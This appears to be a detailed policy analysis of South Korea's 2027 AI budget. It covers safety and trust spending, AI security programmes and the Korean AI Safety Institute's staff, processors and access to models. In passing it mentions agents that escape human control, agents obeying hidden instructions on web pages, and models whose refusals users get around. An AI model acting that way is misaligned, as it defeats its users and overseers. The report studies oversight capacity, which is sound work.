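The budget 장 reported for the ministry's AI safety technology programme grows by 7.3 billion won in 2027, and the budget for the whole safety and trust class grows by about the same amount. The match could be a coincidence, but it is good evidence that the programme is in the class and accounts for all of its growth. If the programme is in the class, the rest of the class stays at about 12.2 billion won in both years.

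| Kind of work | Money | Part of the 27.4 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Research on AI safety technology | 7.9 billion won in 2026, 15.2 billion in 2027 | Very likely |
| Field trial of deepfake detection | 2.7 billion in 2026 | Probably |
| Research against deepfake crime | 3 billion in 2026, 7 billion in 2027 | Probably not |
| Evaluation, verification and red-teaming | Unclear | Yes, by the ministry's description |
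| Ethics and impact assessment | Unclear | Yes, by the ministry's description |

On this reading, research makes up 55% of the class in 2027, up from 39% in 2026. Research is 0.16% of the ministry's AI budget, very slightly more than a year earlier. The safety share falls because the other work in the class gets no more money while the AI budget nearly doubles.

Some of the new research money may only replace older grants. The explainable-AI project at KAIST and the ETRI project on AI that judges its own competence both end in December 2026. If the ministry counted them outside the safety programme, the programme's recorded budget would double even if total spending on trustworthy AI hardly rose.

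A second research programme could include some safety work. The ministry is raising its spending on what it calls human-centred, next-generation AI from 7 billion to 16 billion won. The programme funds research towards more general AI, and the government's 2024 plan put research on controlling such systems under the same goal. Counting the whole programme as safety research would bring the total to 31.2 billion won, or 0.33% of the AI budget, but that is certainly too high, because much of the programme must be about making AI more capable.

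It is less clear whether the safety and trust class includes the deepfake research. The class covers responses to deepfakes, but the ministry lists this research outside its AI budget, with technology against drugs and disasters. If the research were in the class, funding for the other work there would have had to fall by about 4 billion won to match the totals. More likely, the class includes other deepfake spending and the 27.4 billion won leaves this research out. Adding the research's 7 billion won would raise the share from 0.29% to 0.36%.

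### The programme against AI misuse

One likely source of that other deepfake money is a programme run by the ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA). Their call for proposals, *2026년 AI 역기능 대응 기술 실증‧확산사업(R&D연계형) 공고* (2026), defines its subject broadly as problems caused by people deliberately misusing AI or using it in harmful ways its makers did not intend. Its examples are deepfakes, voice phishing, copyright infringement and biased algorithms.

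The call offered 2.7 billion won to a single project, which had to test deepfake detection that runs on the user's own device. Checking a video on a phone instead of sending it to a company's server helps with privacy and speed. A detector that works in a data centre may be too large for a phone, so the project also had to make an existing detector smaller.

Applicants had to use technology that came from state-funded research with results since 2023 and had reached at least the sixth of nine levels of technical readiness, which usually means a working prototype. They also needed a user, such as a bank, a telecoms company or an online platform, to try the detector in real conditions, though a company that could both supply and use the technology could apply alone. The companies had to pay part of the cost. Work was to begin in March 2026 and end by 18 December.

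This is a sensible way to get finished research into use, and a good detector could protect people from fraud. But it would not help test whether a model gives dangerous advice or an agent ignores its instructions. The call lists bias among the problems it is meant to address, but all of its money went to deepfakes.

If the trial was part of the safety and trust class and gets the same amount in 2027, about 9.5 billion won would be left for all of evaluation, verification, red-teaming, ethics and impact assessment. That would buy about 25 of the processors planned for the frontier model. It is unclear whether the class includes the Korean AI Safety Institute's running costs or any teaching of AI ethics, which the ministry may count under university courses and public training instead.

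### Adding AI security

Jeong put the combined share of safety and AI security at about 2.5% of the AI budget, or roughly 236 billion won. Of that, 27.4 billion won is for safety and trust, which leaves about 208 billion for AI security, more than seven times as much.

Four security programmes explain most of that sum:

| Programme | 2026 (billion won) | 2027 proposal (billion won) |
|---|---|---|
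| Help for small firms against AI threats | 0 | 70 |
| AI cyber shield dome | 0 | 55 |
| Preparation for training security models | 0 | 50 |
| Technology for building security into AI systems | 3.6 | 7.2 |

Only the last of these is close to AI safety. An agent that obeys hidden instructions on a web page has a security weakness, but it may also act against its user's wishes, so researchers in both fields study the problem. Adding only this programme to safety and trust gives 34.6 billion won, or 0.37% of the AI budget. The other three mainly help people defend computer networks, often with AI.

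The help for small firms shows the difference. In late November, the ministry was seeking 50 billion won for one part of it, which would cover 10,000 small and medium-sized companies, according to 최 and 서 (2026), in *중소·중견 AI 보안 예산 500억 확대⋯지원 대상 1만 곳으로*. That averages 5 million won per company. KISA would have each company's systems checked for weaknesses and then help pay for a subscription to a cloud security service. A parts maker that can't afford its own security staff could benefit a great deal, even if it uses no AI.

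The security models also serve a different purpose from safety testing. Bae told lawmakers on 6 October that Korea needed one soon because its frontier model would take time, and promised to bring forward the scheduled date of July 2027 (안 and 서, 2026, *[2026 국감] "AI 해킹 관련 센터 운영 예산 반영 안돼"*). A model that is good at finding weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders, so building one creates more work for safety testers.

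Including security also turns the falling share into a rising one. Safety and security together had an estimated 50 billion won in 2026, about 1% of the ministry's AI budget, compared with 2.5% in the 2027 proposal. This assumes that the roughly 26 billion won of AI security spending outside these four programmes was the same in 2026, and that no other security programme ended that year. The government can therefore reasonably say that a growing share of its AI money is going to safety and security combined, while Lee Ju-hee can reasonably say that the share for safety alone is shrinking.

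After the audit, 박 reported a case for more safety money based on both AI-driven hacking and agents that escape human control. In the ministry's classification, hacking falls mostly under AI security, for which the proposal already included 175 billion won in new projects. The agents fall under safety and trust, which gained 7.3 billion won.

According to 강, the ministry's entire budget for information protection and cybersecurity grew from 325 billion won in 2024 to 366 billion in 2026, but fell from 28% to 7.2% of the size of its AI budget. The 28% and 7.2% figures aren't shares of AI spending, because the two budgets overlap only in part. The need to protect a bank's customers from ordinary hackers also doesn't depend on how many processors the state buys. Money for responding to hacking shrank slightly in 2026, from 79.5 to 79.1 billion won, a decline that *AI 예산 5조원 넘었는데, 해킹 대응은 790억원*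 (박, 2026) also reports.

The ministry answered critics at the audit by pointing to a 44% rise in its information-protection budget, as 서 (2026) reported in *[2026 국감] 금융권 해킹에 '부처 칸막이' 질타…배경훈 "과기정통부가 대응 주도"*. If that rise is measured from the 2026 budget of 366 billion won, it comes to about 161 billion won. The three new AI security projects would be enough to account for all of it, so officials may be counting the same money both as AI spending and as better protection against hackers. Each count is legitimate, but adding the two increases would overstate the new money.

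### How much of the ratio comes from processors

Processors account for 3.85 trillion of the 6.149 trillion won for performance and infrastructure in 2027. Excluding processors from both years changes the ratio greatly, and excluding the training data for advanced models changes it again.

| Spending counted under performance and infrastructure | 2026 | 2027 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 141 to 1 | 224 to 1 |
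| Without processors | 38 to 1 | 84 to 1 |
| Without processors or the training data | 36 to 1 | 55 to 1 |

Spending on processors accounts for most of the ratio's size but only part of its rise. Processors make up 53% of the increase in performance and infrastructure spending between 2026 and 2027, and training data makes up another 23%. If the ministry had kept processor spending at the 2026 level, the ratio would still have risen from 141 to 160.

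Without processors and training data, the ratio for 2026 is 36 to 1, as the last row of the table shows, the same as the overall ratio for 2024. The ministry's whole AI budget in 2024 was little more than half of what it set aside for processors in 2026, so it can't have included equipment purchases on the later scale. The balance between safety and ordinary work on AI may therefore have hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, with equipment accounting for nearly all of the increase in the overall ratio. The balance does change in 2027, when the ratio rises by half even without the equipment and data.

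There is a good case for treating processors separately, because they are expensive and the state will use them for years, whereas most safety spending pays for a year of someone's work. If the ministry spread the cost of its 2026 and 2027 purchases over five years each, the 2027 ratio would be about 127 to 1. A safety team also doesn't need to grow whenever NVIDIA's processors become more expensive.

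The argument for counting processors is that the government chose to spend the money this way. Evaluators need processors too, so buying thousands for developers and apparently few for testers does show a priority. If processors are excluded, safety and trust would still get only 0.49% of the ministry's remaining AI money, down from 0.67% in 2026.

### Other totals to compare it with

The government's total AI budget for 2027 is about 16.5 trillion won. The science ministry's 27.4 billion won for safety is 0.17% of that, but this is a minimum, because other ministries may also fund safety. The intelligence service, for instance, is supposed to set up red-teaming for public-sector AI. For the national share to reach 1%, the other ministries would need to spend about 138 billion won on safety, five times as much as the science ministry.

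Spending on safety research is better compared with other research spending. The final 2027 budget has 4.0 trillion won for AI research across all ministries, according to 정. The 15.2 billion won for safety technology is 0.38% of that, up from 0.33% in 2026. It is also 0.73% of the 2.08 trillion won that Edaily gives for the ministry's digital research, up from 0.47% a year earlier. Both shares are still small, but they are minimums because projects with other names may also include relevant work.

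The largest uncertainty is how much safety work developers do with their ordinary budgets. If 1% of performance and infrastructure spending paid for safety work, it would add 61.5 billion won and bring the total to 88.9 billion, or 0.94% of the ministry's AI budget. The 1% is only an assumption, but even a 0.45% share would exceed the safety and trust budget.

Much of this hidden work would have to consist of computing time or data, such as examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, because processors and training data make up about three quarters of performance and infrastructure spending. Developers could record both fairly easily if the ministry asked for the figures.

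### Which figure to use

| Question | Spending to count | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the ministry set aside for safety? | Safety and trust, out of its AI budget | 0.29% |
| How much does it set aside, apart from buying processors? | Safety and trust, out of its AI budget without processors | 0.49% |
| How much AI research is about safety? | Safety technology, out of all ministries' AI research | At least 0.38% |
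| How much goes to protection against both AI failures and attacks? | Safety and trust plus AI security, out of the ministry's AI budget | About 2.5% |
| How much does the whole state set aside for safety? | Safety and trust, out of the government AI budget | At least 0.17% |
| How much would there be if developers also did safety work? | Safety and trust plus 1% of performance and infrastructure | 0.94%, on an assumption |

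The 224 to 1 ratio shows only how the ministry divides money between building AI and checking it, which is a narrower question than any of these. It would make a poor target because it could fall without any new safety work. It would drop to 84 to 1 if the ministry cancelled the processors, or to about 26 to 1 if the ministry moved AI security into the safety class. A target for the amount spent on evaluation and safety research would be harder to meet by relabelling, provided the ministry published the programmes it counted.

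## Does lack of money hold Korean safety work back?

Lack of money holds back some Korean safety work, especially testing that needs many processors. The Korean AI Safety Institute had a budget of 8.9 billion won in 2026 and six people who tested models. Doubling that budget would add less than 0.1% to the science ministry's AI spending for 2027, so the government could easily afford it. But money alone wouldn't persuade companies to hand over unreleased models, and training more evaluators would take years.

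Safety gets 0.3% of the ministry's AI budget, but that share alone doesn't show whether safety work is short of money. Testing a model costs far less than building one, so a small share could be enough if it paid for the tests Korea needs.

### The institute's budget, staff and computing

The most detailed figures come from Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party lawmaker, who obtained them from the ministry and the institute in September 2026. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (김, 2026) reports that the institute's evaluation office had seven people, one of whom worked on law and standards. The other six tested whether models could help with hacking, give out dangerous biological information or let users get around their safeguards.

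| Year | Budget | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (from late November) | Unclear | 10 from ETRI and others on loan, as planned | Unclear |
| 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 2026 | 8.9 billion won | 7 in the evaluation office, 6 of them technical; total unclear | 5 servers, 2 of them rented |
| 2027 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; the institute has asked for a shielded test facility |

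The 2024 staffing figures come from a plan that the government published a month before the institute opened. According to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the institute was to have policy, evaluation and technology divisions, and to add about 20 people to the original ten after 2025. If it has done so, it has about 30 staff, and the six evaluators are a fifth of them. Those six are only the testers, and some people in the technology division presumably do safety research too.

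The institute's money probably comes from the ministry's safety and trust budget. In 2026 that budget had about 12.2 billion won for things other than research on safety technology. The institute's 8.9 billion and the deepfake trial's 2.7 billion would account for 11.6 billion of it. The close match could be a coincidence, and the institute may get some of its money from the research programme instead. But if its money does come from the non-research part, the institute can expect little more in 2027 unless it wins some of the research money, because only the research part of the safety and trust budget is growing.

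Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) compared the six evaluators with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States, but the British figure is the entire staff of the AI Security Institute, of whom more than 100 are technical. If the Korean institute has about 30 staff, the British one is about seven times as large, rather than 33 times. It is unclear which jobs the American figure covers. Lee Jeong-heon's data also include budgets of about 122 billion won for Britain, 23 billion for the United States and, after a supplementary budget, over 80 billion for Japan. Korea spends about a fourteenth as much as Britain and two fifths as much as the United States. The staffing gap may widen, because the United States plans to have 80 people and Japan plans to go from 31 to 60 this year and eventually to about 200.

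### What the AI Basic Act asks of the state

The AI Basic Act combined 19 bills. The Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. It puts most of the work of evaluation on companies:

- A company whose model took more than a set amount of computing to train must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks, prepare for accidents, and send the results to the science ministry.
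- A company must check in advance whether its product is high-impact AI, which can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, for instance in medicine or lending. It can ask the ministry to confirm the answer.
- A company that offers high-impact AI must manage its risks, keep a person in charge of it and record what it has done for safety. It should also try to assess the effects on basic rights.

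The ministry has to explain how companies should do this, assess what they submit and investigate suspected violations. The Act allows the science minister to run a safety institute, whose work includes analysing risks, developing ways to evaluate AI and helping to make the largest models safe. The Act also allows the government to fund the institute, but sets no minimum amount. It does not require the state to test any model itself, before or after release.

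So the institute isn't obviously short of money by the standard of the law. But six evaluators can repeat only a few of the tests that companies report, and the ministry has to accept the other results without checking them.

The Act's strictest duty probably doesn't yet apply to the teams in the sovereign model contest. The government set the computing threshold at 10^26 calculations. Suppose each processor does 10^15 useful calculations a second, which is roughly what a recent NVIDIA processor manages in training:

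- A contest team with 1,000 processors does 10^18 calculations a second, so it would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the threshold.
- A frontier developer with 25,000 such processors would take 4 million seconds, or about 46 days.

The developer of the frontier model could therefore cross the threshold in its first big training run. The ministry would then have to judge the safety of a model far more capable than any earlier Korean one, from a project it had funded itself. The institute needs its evaluators and equipment ready before then.

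Other parts of the government are also creating evaluation work. The state procurement agency is developing criteria for the reliability, transparency and risk management of AI products that public bodies buy. The institute could take on part of this work, and part of the constant inspection of domestic models under the national action plan, because few other public bodies have people who know how to test a model.

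### What the institute does with six evaluators

The institute evaluated 42 models in the 16 months to April 2026. Even if all six evaluators had been there throughout and had done nothing else, they could have spent only about 2.3 person-months on each model. That is enough to run a standard set of questions and look closely at a few answers, but probably too little to find out how an agent behaves over long tasks in hacking, biology and several other fields.

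The evaluators have since taken on harder tests. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, describes a visit to the institute in Seongnam, south of Seoul, where staff showed a platform for evaluating models. The evaluators now test the newest Korean and foreign models for cybersecurity and national security risks, and for what agents may do on their own. The institute has learned a lot in two years, and its director, Kim Myung-joo, thinks its main achievement is being able to look for risks before a service launches.

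Some of the institute's other work needs neither processors nor access to models. Every three months it publishes a forecast of the AI safety debate, based on which words appear together in news reports. Experts then use the results to write scenarios. The third forecast, *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026), ranked "regulation" first on two of three measures of how central a word is, and the fourth, in May, ranked "governance" first on all three. The forecasts may help officials follow the debate, but they reflect journalists' interests more than what models can do.

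The institute's own experts also translated the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research, and added Korean examples. The Korean edition came out in March 2026, after the British institute had published the next year's report (*2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026). A translation is useful to Korean officials and students, but it is a strange job for scarce specialists. The delay is consistent with the institute having too few people, though the translation could also have been a low priority.

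The institute expects to take on more work. In a November 2026 interview, Kim said it hoped to open a website in early 2027 where people can report harm from AI and get information or a referral to the right agency. On 12 November the ministry and the institute had also launched a panel of 80 volunteers who report errors and dangers. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them to the companies. If each volunteer sent one report a month and each report took half a day to check, the checking would occupy about two full-time staff.

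Korea's institute can save some effort by sharing methods. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a July 2026 meeting in Seoul of an international network of such bodies, whose ten members include Korea. The network had just completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation, and the British institute had released a handbook for engineers. Korea doesn't need to pay to develop all of this again, but it still has to write tests in Korean and run them.

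### Processors

The institute is short of processors, and it can't fix that with its current budget. A server usually holds eight processors, so five servers would have about 40, compared with about 1,000 for a team in the sovereign model contest.

Lee Jeong-heon's office thought that five servers were too few to test trillion-parameter models properly. The arithmetic supports this. At one byte per parameter, such a model needs a terabyte of memory just to load. A server with eight older 80-gigabyte processors has 0.64 terabytes, so each copy of the model would need two servers and the institute could run two copies at most. A server with eight newer B200 processors has roughly 1.4 terabytes and could hold a copy by itself. It is unclear which kind the institute has. Either way, an agent test that evaluators have to repeat hundreds of times would tie up much of the equipment for days.

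The budget for the free public AI service implies a price of at most 125 million won a year for each B200 processor. Renting 100 more processors could therefore cost up to 12.5 billion won a year, well over the institute's whole budget.

But the institute doesn't have to rent them, because the science ministry could lend it 100 of the state's own. That would slightly slow another user's start. The shortage therefore depends more on who gets the equipment than on how much money the government has.

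Evaluators need their own processors for only some tests. They can test a commercial model, such as those of OpenAI or Anthropic, by sending questions to the company's computers and paying for the answers. They need their own processors for open-weight models, and for secret or dangerous tests that they don't want to run on anybody else's machines.

### Access to models

Kim named access as the institute's main unsolved problem. The institute wants to test new models before release, but companies don't give it access just because it wants to test them. Kim wants to get access through diplomacy and new rules while the institute improves its testing.

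Money can help only indirectly, by paying for better equipment and more experienced evaluators. These make a tester more likely to find faults that a developer's own staff missed, which gives the developer more reason to cooperate. Kim also wants other countries to accept Korean results, which would make a Korean test useful to companies that sell abroad because they wouldn't have to repeat nearly the same evaluation in each country.

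Access matters most for testing what a model could do without its safeguards. A model may refuse to explain how to break into a power station even though it could, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. To measure the danger, evaluators need a version that doesn't refuse. They can often make one themselves if the model is open-weight, but only the developer can supply one for a closed model, however much the institute spends.

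The ministry could make access a condition of state support for Korean models at almost no cost, so a lack of money can't explain why it hasn't. Korea depends on goodwill for access to American models. *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까* (김, 2026) reported growing calls for Korea to strengthen its testing after Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, named Britain as the country to lead on international AI safety standards.

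### Pay and hiring rules

The AI service unit could fill only seven of its 26 posts, which is the best evidence that the state finds it hard to hire AI specialists. An industry source said that even private companies are very short of AI developers, and that few people would take a pay cut to join the government without a strong sense of mission. With bonuses, some AI staff at large companies earn 200 million won a year, about twice the normal pay ceiling for most of the unit's posts.

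The unit was short of specialists, but it also had little money for wages. Its running budget for 2027 was 6.8 billion won, while its wage budgets for 2026 and 2027 together came to only 686 million. At 90 million won a year each, that would pay seven people for about 13 months, or all 26 for three and a half months. Even if all 26 specialists had accepted, the ministry couldn't have kept them unless it meant to pay some of them from another budget.

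The unit shows that a large budget can still fail to pay for staff, because officials can increase a programme's total without raising the pay ceiling or the wage budget. If they did the same with safety, the institute might get new servers and research projects but still have six evaluators.

The comparison has limits. The unit was hiring civil servants on fixed terms to write software, whereas the institute belongs to ETRI, whose researchers aren't civil servants. A young researcher may also accept lower pay for a chance to test the newest models, which is hard to do elsewhere in Korea. There are no published figures on how many people have applied to the institute or turned it down.

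Lee Jeong-heon thinks the institute's position inside ETRI makes it harder to hire specialists and test independently. Lee wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and control over its staff. That could let the director offer better pay and decide faster. It would also end the institute's conflict of interest over models that ETRI helps to build. But it wouldn't make the budget larger. Thirty people at 150 million won each would take 4.5 billion won of the 8.9 billion won budget, leaving the rest for computing, offices and research.

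Kim has suggested another way around the pay rules, which is to let private companies do some of the testing. Kim thinks the institute can't carry out every safety evaluation and should help specialised companies reach a world standard. SelectStar, a Korean company that 정 visited, already tests the AI services that businesses use and red-teams them for weaknesses.

Paying private companies to do the testing is the easiest way to turn a bigger budget into more tests, because they can pay their staff what they like. But a company that earns most of its money from AI developers may hesitate to fail one of them, and the government may not want outsiders to handle tests about weapons. Private testers would also recruit from the same small group of people as the institute, which could lose staff to them.

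### Too few safety researchers, and the 2024 cut

There doesn't seem to be a count of Korean AI safety researchers, so the evidence that they are scarce is mostly what people in the field say. Park Ji-hwan of ThinkforBL told 김 that the government has programmes to train people in AI, chips and security, but none that offers a curriculum, practical work and assessment for specialists in AI reliability. Park's company runs such training, so it would gain from public funding. The claim is still plausible, since the ministry's published plans for AI talent are mostly about building and using AI.

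Money can solve this problem, but slowly, because a doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish in the early 2030s. Meanwhile, the institute could draw on people who aren't AI researchers. Kim pointed out that testing whether a model helps to make dangerous chemicals takes different knowledge from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted. Korea has many chemists and psychologists, and they could learn to work with an AI evaluator much faster than a student could become one.

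Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University made a related suggestion in December, to bring retired AI specialists into projects at universities and small firms, as 김 reported. Ko was thinking of industry in general, but retired researchers could also supervise students in safety. Many will have worked on older kinds of AI, so they would be more useful for teaching careful experimental design than for testing the newest agents.

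The 2024 cut may have made the shortage worse. A student who began a doctorate on explainable AI in 2022 would be finishing around 2026, so each one who changed subject or left in 2024 is one fewer candidate for the institute now. Students who saw this happen may also have chosen a subject with more secure funding.

Other evidence suggests that the cut deserves little of the blame. The AI service unit also couldn't hire the experienced people it wanted, most of whom would have finished their training long before 2024. Companies everywhere began competing for AI specialists after ChatGPT's release, and would have drawn people out of Korean laboratories even if the research budget had stayed the same. The cut could even have helped the institute hire its first staff, because other state laboratories were hiring fewer people at the time.

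The lasting effect is therefore probably real but smaller than the effect of private pay. Measuring it would require finding out where students on trustworthiness projects in 2023 had gone by 2026 and comparing them with students on other AI projects.

### The vulnerability centre

The government clearly withheld money in one case. The cabinet's 2027 proposal left out the running costs of KISA's new vulnerability centre, although the science ministry had asked for them.

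The government had listed about 1,200 companies, in fields such as finance, medicine and energy, where an attack would do the most damage. Lee Ju-hee complained at the October audit that break-ins still continued, especially at financial companies, and argued that the state should protect companies according to the harm an attack could cause rather than their size, 안 and 서 reported.

Bae's explanation was that other priorities came first in a tight budget. That is hard to accept as a general account of AI spending, because the same proposal raised the ministry's AI budget by 84%. It makes sense only if the processors and the frontier model came first and everything else competed for what remained. It is unclear how much the ministry had asked for, or whether the Assembly added the money in December.

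The centre didn't get the money even though KISA was already doing this kind of work. Although the centre deals with AI security, its case weakens the idea that protective work stays small only because there is nobody to do it.

### The government's reply and the December plan

The government's safety and trust budget is growing by 36%, 박 reported. The increase of 7.3 billion won is small next to the AI budget but large next to the institute. If an evaluator costs 200 million won a year, including equipment and other expenses, the increase would pay for about 36 evaluators, six times the present number. However, the money appears to be for developing safety technology, and much of it may go to universities and companies. This research could produce better tests in a few years, but it won't do much to increase the number of people who can run them in 2027.

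The rest of the reply is a national safety plan due in December 2026. Coverage of the audit presented the December date as the ministry's answer to Lee Ju-hee (Edaily put it in a headline), but the ministry had announced it six days before. According to 김 (2026), in *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*, the plan has three parts:

- a national system for managing AI safety
- a stronger ability to respond to the dangers of the most advanced AI
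- safer AI in daily life

A working group of about 25 people began discussing it in October. Its members come from the ministry, the National AI Strategy Committee, the safety institute, three other public bodies, Korean and foreign AI companies, universities and the legal field. Lee Jin-soo, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said the government had been laying the groundwork to balance innovation and safety, but now needed to strengthen the country's ability to deal with advanced AI.

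Including the companies in the group could help with access, because the members could agree on how the institute would test a model without exposing trade secrets. It could also weaken the plan, because developers have an interest in keeping the tests voluntary.

There was no sign of the finished plan by 5 December. On 25 November, Bae was still saying that the government would build a comprehensive response to AI threats, according to 연. The ministry's announcement of the plan included no funding figure.

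New money will be hard to get in 2027. The cabinet settled its budget proposal on 1 September, a month before the working group started, and the Assembly passed the final budget on 2 December. To fund anything new, officials would have to move money between programmes, draw on the Future Response Fund or ask for a supplementary budget. Otherwise the plan would have to wait for the 2028 budget, which ministries will start to prepare in the spring of 2027. The ministry could act sooner on processors and access to Korean models, which need no new budget.
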